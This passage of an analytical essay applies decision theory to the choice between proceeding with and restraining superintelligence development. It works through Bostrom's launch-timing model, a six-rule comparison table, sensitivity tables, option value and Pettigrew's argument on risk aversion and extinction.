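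People could also wait while safety research lowers the risk, but in the model about one person in 40 dies during each year of waiting. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is today's yearly death rate (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent. If research cuts it by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is about nine years away, at a risk of 19 percent. If research cuts it by only a hundredth each year, waiting gains too little, and the model recommends launching at once.

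Bostrom qualifies his analysis heavily. He counts only people alive now, and he writes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. In some versions he allows that extra years may matter less to someone who already has many, since few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. With the adjustment he takes from health economics, the simple cut-off falls only to about 93 percent. He advises moving quickly towards powerful AI and then pausing briefly before releasing it fully, because researchers would learn most from the finished system. He also warns that the apparatus for enforcing a pause could push the world towards totalitarian rule.

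In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom regards the restriction to living people as a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions. He argues that most people care about more than their own years of well-being, and doubts that they would typically accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone takes the gamble, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

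The result depends heavily on leaving out future people. Eight billion people have 0.32 trillion years of life ahead of them if each lives another 40 years, and 11.2 trillion if each lives another 1,400. Suppose later generations would live a further 80 trillion years in total with or without superintelligence, enough for eight billion people at a time over 10,000 years. Launching superintelligence then adds to total years of life only if the extinction risk is below about 12 percent. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, the cut-off is about 0.14 percent. Bostrom could reply that superintelligence might protect later generations from other dangers, which would raise the cut-off by an unknown amount.

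The simple model treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97 percent of people. Parfit thought that going from nearly everyone dead to everyone dead would account for most of the harm. The model also ignores bad governance, so it would count 1,400 years under a tyrant as a success.

### One choice, six rules

Suppose, using invented figures, that a government can either let the development of superintelligence proceed or join a treaty to restrain it. The government scores a good future at 100, lasting misrule at 40 and extinction at 0. Proceeding carries a 5 percent chance of misrule and a chance *p* of extinction, which nobody can narrow beyond a range of 1 to 25 percent. Restraining carries a 30 percent chance of misrule and a 0.5 percent chance of extinction.

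The expected value of proceeding is 100 × (0.95 − *p*) + 40 × 0.05, or 97 − 100*p*, which falls from 96 to 72 as *p* rises. The expected value of restraining is 100 × 0.695 + 40 × 0.30, or 81.5. The two are equal when *p* is 15.5 percent.

| Rule | What it compares | Proceeding | Restraining | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the range | Expected value at *p* = 13% | 84 | 81.5 | Proceed |
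| Maxmin expected utility | Lowest expected value | 72 | 81.5 | Restrain |
| Minimax regret | Largest possible regret | 9.5 | 14.5 | Proceed |
| Hurwicz's rule, equal weights | Average of lowest and highest expected value | 84 | 81.5 | Proceed |
| Kavka's rule | Total chance of disaster | 6% to 30% | 30.5% | Proceed |
| Maximin | Worst outcome | Extinction | Extinction | None |

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, describe the standard approach to such a choice. The first step is to discard any "dominated" option, meaning one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Neither option is dominated here, because proceeding is better below 15.5 percent and worse above it. The second step is to choose among the remaining options, and Dominitz and Manski write that decision theory doesn't rank the rules for doing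 so.

Using the midpoint means acting as if *p* were 13 percent. This is simple, but it treats a vague range like a known probability, which Ellsberg's thoughtful subjects refused to do.

Maxmin expected utility picks the option whose lowest expected value across the range is highest. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalized the rule in 1989, and Soares attacked it with his example of the two boxes. It fits the choices of Ellsberg's subjects better, because it picks the bets with known odds in his urn example. Here it picks restraint, because the expected value of proceeding could be as low as 72.

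Savage thought it too pessimistic to look only at the worst case. In 1951 he suggested minimax regret, which picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the shortfall from the best available choice. If *p* is really 25 percent, a government that proceeded gets 72 when it could have had 81.5, a regret of 9.5. If *p* is 1 percent, a government that restrained gets 81.5 when it could have had 96, a regret of 14.5. The rule selects proceeding because its largest regret is smaller.

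As with RAND's measure of regret, however, adding an option can change the result. Suppose the government could also pay for a crash programme of defences, worth 90 if *p* is 25 percent but only 70 if it is 1 percent. The government would not choose the programme, because its regret could reach 26. But its availability would raise the largest regret from proceeding to 18, above the 14.5 from restraining, so the government would switch to restraint.

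The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each option by giving its lowest expected value a weight of *w* and its highest a weight of 1 − *w*, so a larger *w* means more pessimism. Proceeding then scores 96 − 24*w*, which is higher than 81.5 as long as *w* is below about 0.6. The rule can describe how pessimistic a government is, but it provides no basis for choosing one *w* over another.

With two options and linear values, as here, minimax regret, the midpoint rule and an equally weighted Hurwicz rule always agree, because each depends only on whether the break-even point is above the middle of the range. Their agreement therefore doesn't provide three independent reasons to proceed.

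Kavka's rule favours proceeding too, but at the top of the range the difference is only half a percentage point, hardly the clear difference the rule requires. Maximin doesn't favour either option, since both might end in extinction. But if the uncertainty is about the value of *p*, and each option is judged by its expected value, maximin becomes Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, which favours restraint. Robust satisficing can favour either option, depending on the lowest expected value that counts as acceptable. If it is 80, restraint passes across the whole range, while proceeding passes only when *p* is at most 17 percent. If it is 85, restraint never passes.

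### Changing the values and the odds

Disagreements about values and probabilities can matter more than the choice of rule.

| Change | Proceeding | Restraining | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 to 72 | 81.5 | 15.5% |
| Extinction scores −1,000 | 86 to −178 | 76.5 | 1.9% |
| Misrule scores −10 | 93.5 to 69.5 | 66.5 | 28% |
| Restraint brings misrule with 10% probability | 96 to 72 | 93.5 | 3.5% |
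| Restraint brings misrule with 10% to 60% probability | 96 to 72 | 93.5 to 63.5 | 3.5% to 33.5% |

The original scores make extinction less than twice as bad as misrule, with a loss of 100 points against 60. Anyone who shares Parfit's view of the future will think extinction is far worse than that. If extinction loses *L* points, the break-even value of *p* is 0.005 + 15/*L*. Scoring extinction at −1,000 makes *L* 1,100 and lowers the break-even to about 1.9 percent, near the bottom of the range. The midpoint, maxmin and minimax regret then all favour restraint. Kavka's rule still favours proceeding, but its requirement that the disasters be comparable no longer holds. The break-even never falls below 0.5 percent, the chance that restraint ends in extinction, however large *L* becomes. Treating extinction as infinitely bad therefore wouldn't determine the choice, as with nuclear disarmament.

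*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) gives a reason for keeping *L* small. It argues that we may be completely ignorant of whether life thousands or millions of years from now will be good or bad on balance. If good and bad futures are equally likely and equally extreme, they cancel, and the expected loss from extinction shrinks to roughly the deaths it causes. This argument relies on the principle of indifference, which has known problems, but less than complete ignorance is enough to make the choice difficult. If the right score for extinction could be anything from −1,000 to 0, the break-even probability could be anything from 1.9 to 15.5 percent with everything else fixed.

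Giving misrule a lower score favors proceeding. If misrule scores −10, which is worse than extinction, proceeding is better at every value of *p* in the range. The same is true of any score below 2, so misrule needn't be worse than extinction. With these numbers, someone who believes life under totalitarian rule is worth nothing, which is close to what Jaspers thought, would have to proceed even at a 25 percent risk of extinction to avoid the larger risk of tyranny.

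The original example is also lopsided, because it gives the chance of extinction a wide range and the chance of misrule a single figure, although permanent tyranny is also very hard to forecast. If the probability that restraint leads to misrule could be anywhere from 10 to 60 percent, restraint could be worth as little as 63.5. The lowest value of proceeding is still 72, so maxmin's caution about unknown odds now favors proceeding over the treaty.

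But proceeding could also lead to tyranny, for instance through the AI-enabled coups that Davidson and his colleagues describe. If the upper bound on its chance of misrule is 40 percent instead of 5, its lowest value falls to 51, and maxmin favours restraint again. The switch happens when that upper bound reaches about 19 percent. So the supposedly cautious rule tends to penalise whichever option an analyst has examined more sceptically. For a fair comparison, the analyst must estimate the ranges for both dangers equally honestly under both options.

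### Who sets the limits of the range

The rules disagree in the original example only because the break-even point lies inside the range for *p*. If the upper limit were 15 percent, proceeding would dominate, and every rule that gives an answer would favour it. If the upper limit rose from 25 to 31 percent, the midpoint and minimax regret would both switch to restraint, and nobody could show that 25 percent is the better limit.

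Dominitz and Manski think deciding well depends mostly on drawing up a realistic list of possibilities. A list that is too short rules things out without good grounds, which they call "incredible certitude". A list that is too long ignores credible information, which they call nihilism. They use these ideas to ask whether AI could outdo people at drawing conclusions from incomplete data, but they apply equally to decisions about building AI.

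Manski's work on missing data shows how wide a range of estimates becomes without assumptions about the missing answers. Suppose that half the members of an expert panel answer a survey, and their average estimate of extinction risk is 6 percent. The others might have said anything from 0 to 100 percent, so the average for the whole panel lies between 3 and 53 percent. Assuming that the others would have answered like the rest brings the estimate back to exactly 6 percent, but under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions make a conclusion less believable. The 2022 tournament had this problem, since about half the experts dropped out. Surveying more people wouldn't solve it if half of them also didn't answer.

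A weaker assumption would narrow the range, but not to a single number. If the average for the half of the panel that didn't answer were within 10 percentage points of the average for those who did, the whole panel's average would lie between 3 and 11 percent. That range might be narrow enough for a decision, but anyone relying on it would have to justify the 10-point limit.

The choice about superintelligence also involves missing information that no survey could supply, because the world will either build it or hold back, and nobody will observe how the other course would have turned out.

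### Keeping options open

So far the government has had to choose once and for all. If it can wait and learn, waiting may be better than either choice. Suppose that *p* is either 1 or 25 percent, with equal chances, and that a few years of research would reveal which. A government that waits can then proceed in the first case, which yields 96 points, and restrain in the second, which yields 81.5. The average is 88.75, compared with 84 for proceeding at once. Economists call the extra 4.75 points option value.

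Waiting has this value only if the government can still change course afterwards. Matthew Barnett and other critics fear that a pause would become permanent. If permanent restraint is worth 81.5 and delay does no other harm, waiting is better than proceeding at once even with a 65 percent chance that the pause becomes permanent. If the delay also loses 3 points, for example because people die of diseases that AI could have cured, the highest acceptable chance falls to about 24 percent.

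The research also has to be good enough to change the decision. A test that identified the true value of *p* 80 percent of the time would be worth about 2.4 points. One that was right less than about 60 percent of the time would be worth nothing, because the government should proceed whatever the result. Bostrom's models include safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. A system with a 25 percent chance of killing everyone would pass such a test three times out of four, so one pass is far weaker evidence than one failure. With such tests, the best policy is to launch sooner after passes and later after failures, rather than on a date fixed in advance.

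*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers a developer that decides each month whether to keep waiting. It compares the danger that another month of research would remove from later development with the danger of waiting that month. If later development carries a 10 percent risk, research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each month, and existing systems add 0.2 percentage points a month, then waiting a month removes 1 point and adds 0.2. Once the remaining risk has fallen to 1 percent, another month removes only 0.1 points, less than the 0.2 it adds. The simplest version assumes that the developer resumes exactly where it left off. In practice, it would have more computing power after the wait, which is the sudden jump that Belrose feared.

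Some kinds of pause preserve the option to resume better than others. Bostrom is least worried about a leading company that slows down while it is still ahead, because that pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. He thinks a strict worldwide ban is the most likely to become permanent, because nobody would be continuing the work. But the leading company's brief pause also leaves the least time for research, so a government can't have both a long period of learning and a guarantee that the pause will end.

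### When caution favours extinction

Someone might reject all these averages and instead give extra weight to bad outcomes. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, shows that this can lead to the alarming recommendation to hasten human extinction. Longtermists hold that the most urgent priorities are to ensure that humanity has a long future and to improve that future. Most of them want to prevent extinction because they expect a long future to be good on balance.

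Pettigrew uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak in which the weight of an outcome depends on its rank as well as its probability. His example is a birdwatcher who can visit a reserve where she is certain to see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected value, 50, but it seems reasonable to choose the first. Buchak's theory applies a function *R* to probabilities, so the even chance of seeing 100 species has weight *R*(½) instead of ½. If *R*(*x*) = *x*^1.5, that chance is worth about as much as seeing 35 species for certain.

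Pettigrew then gives a billion years of happy life a probability of one in 100,000, and a billion years of equally intense misery a probability of one in ten million. Ordinary expected value strongly favours preventing extinction, because the happy future is 100 times as likely. With the same moderate risk aversion, however, the weight on the happy future is about 3 in 100 million and the weight on the miserable one about 15 in 100 million. The miserable future counts nearly five times as much, so extinction, which would rule out both, looks like an improvement. He leaves open whether we should accept this conclusion or take it to discredit the longtermists' values.

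He argues that the conclusion might apply even to people who are not risk-averse themselves. In his example, the leader of a group of roped climbers can't ask the others and has to decide whether to go on in dangerous conditions. Most would want to continue, but a few wouldn't, and he thinks the leader should turn back. If so, anyone deciding for a group should give extra weight to its most cautious members.

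Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, answer that the leader should turn back simply because the others haven't consented to a serious risk of harm. They add that future people have no settled attitudes to risk that we could consult, because our choices affect who will exist and how they will feel about it. Their most practical reply is that anyone afraid of a long miserable future should work directly against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. For any given reduction in the chance of misery, it is better to raise the chance of a good future than the chance of extinction. They also doubt that people would agree to extinction, so pursuing it could cause the suffering it was meant to prevent.

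The choice about superintelligence supports them. Applying Buchak's theory with the same *R* to the original scores lowers the break-even probability only from 15.5 to about 14.9 percent, because the theory gives extra weight to both misrule and extinction. A treaty that cut the chance of misrule from 30 to 10 percent would lower the break-even probability to 3.5 percent. Treaty provisions that limit misrule, such as expiry dates and narrow monitoring, could therefore matter far more to the decision than anyone's attitude to risk.

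### Outcomes nobody has listed

Every rule so far needs a list of outcomes, but ignorance makes that list incomplete. Philosophers and economists call this problem "unawareness". Some outcomes are missing because nobody has thought of them, and others are described so vaguely, as "a good future" for example, that a single description covers possibilities of very different value.

A small amount of unawareness is enough to change the example's result. Suppose each option has a 2.5 percent chance of leading to an outcome not on the list, which could be as good as the good future or as bad as extinction. If restraint's unlisted outcomes were excellent and proceeding's were terrible, proceeding would lose its 2.5-point lead at the midpoint. An analyst can avoid this by assuming that the unlisted outcomes are equally good on both sides, but that is a guess about things nobody has thought of.

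Some philosophers conclude that a person who wants to do the most good for everyone, however distant in time and space, has no grounds for preferring any option to another. They argue that an option can be better or worse depending on how one values the outcomes missing from the analysis, and that the choice between reasonable ways of valuing them is arbitrary. Even an attempt to prevent an AI catastrophe might speed up AI research or start a war. Critics reply that this sets too high a standard for what counts as a reason to act, and that rough estimates are still the best available guide because people have to do something.

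Mogensen and Thorstad consider the idea that a plan which works tolerably in every future people can imagine is also more likely to avoid catastrophe in those they can't, though they aren't sure they would endorse it. A treaty that performed well against every known route to extinction might still fail against an unknown one, and safeguards against tyranny could fail in the same way. But the search for counterexamples in Robust Decision Making does add to the futures people consider, which helps under any decision rule.

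The argument from unawareness is strongest for consequences millions of years away. Even its defenders accept that people can make justified choices about nearer and more familiar goals. A government that answers mainly to people alive now can therefore still compare the dangers of the next few decades. That comparison would leave out most future people, and Bostrom's 97 percent figure also depends on excluding them.
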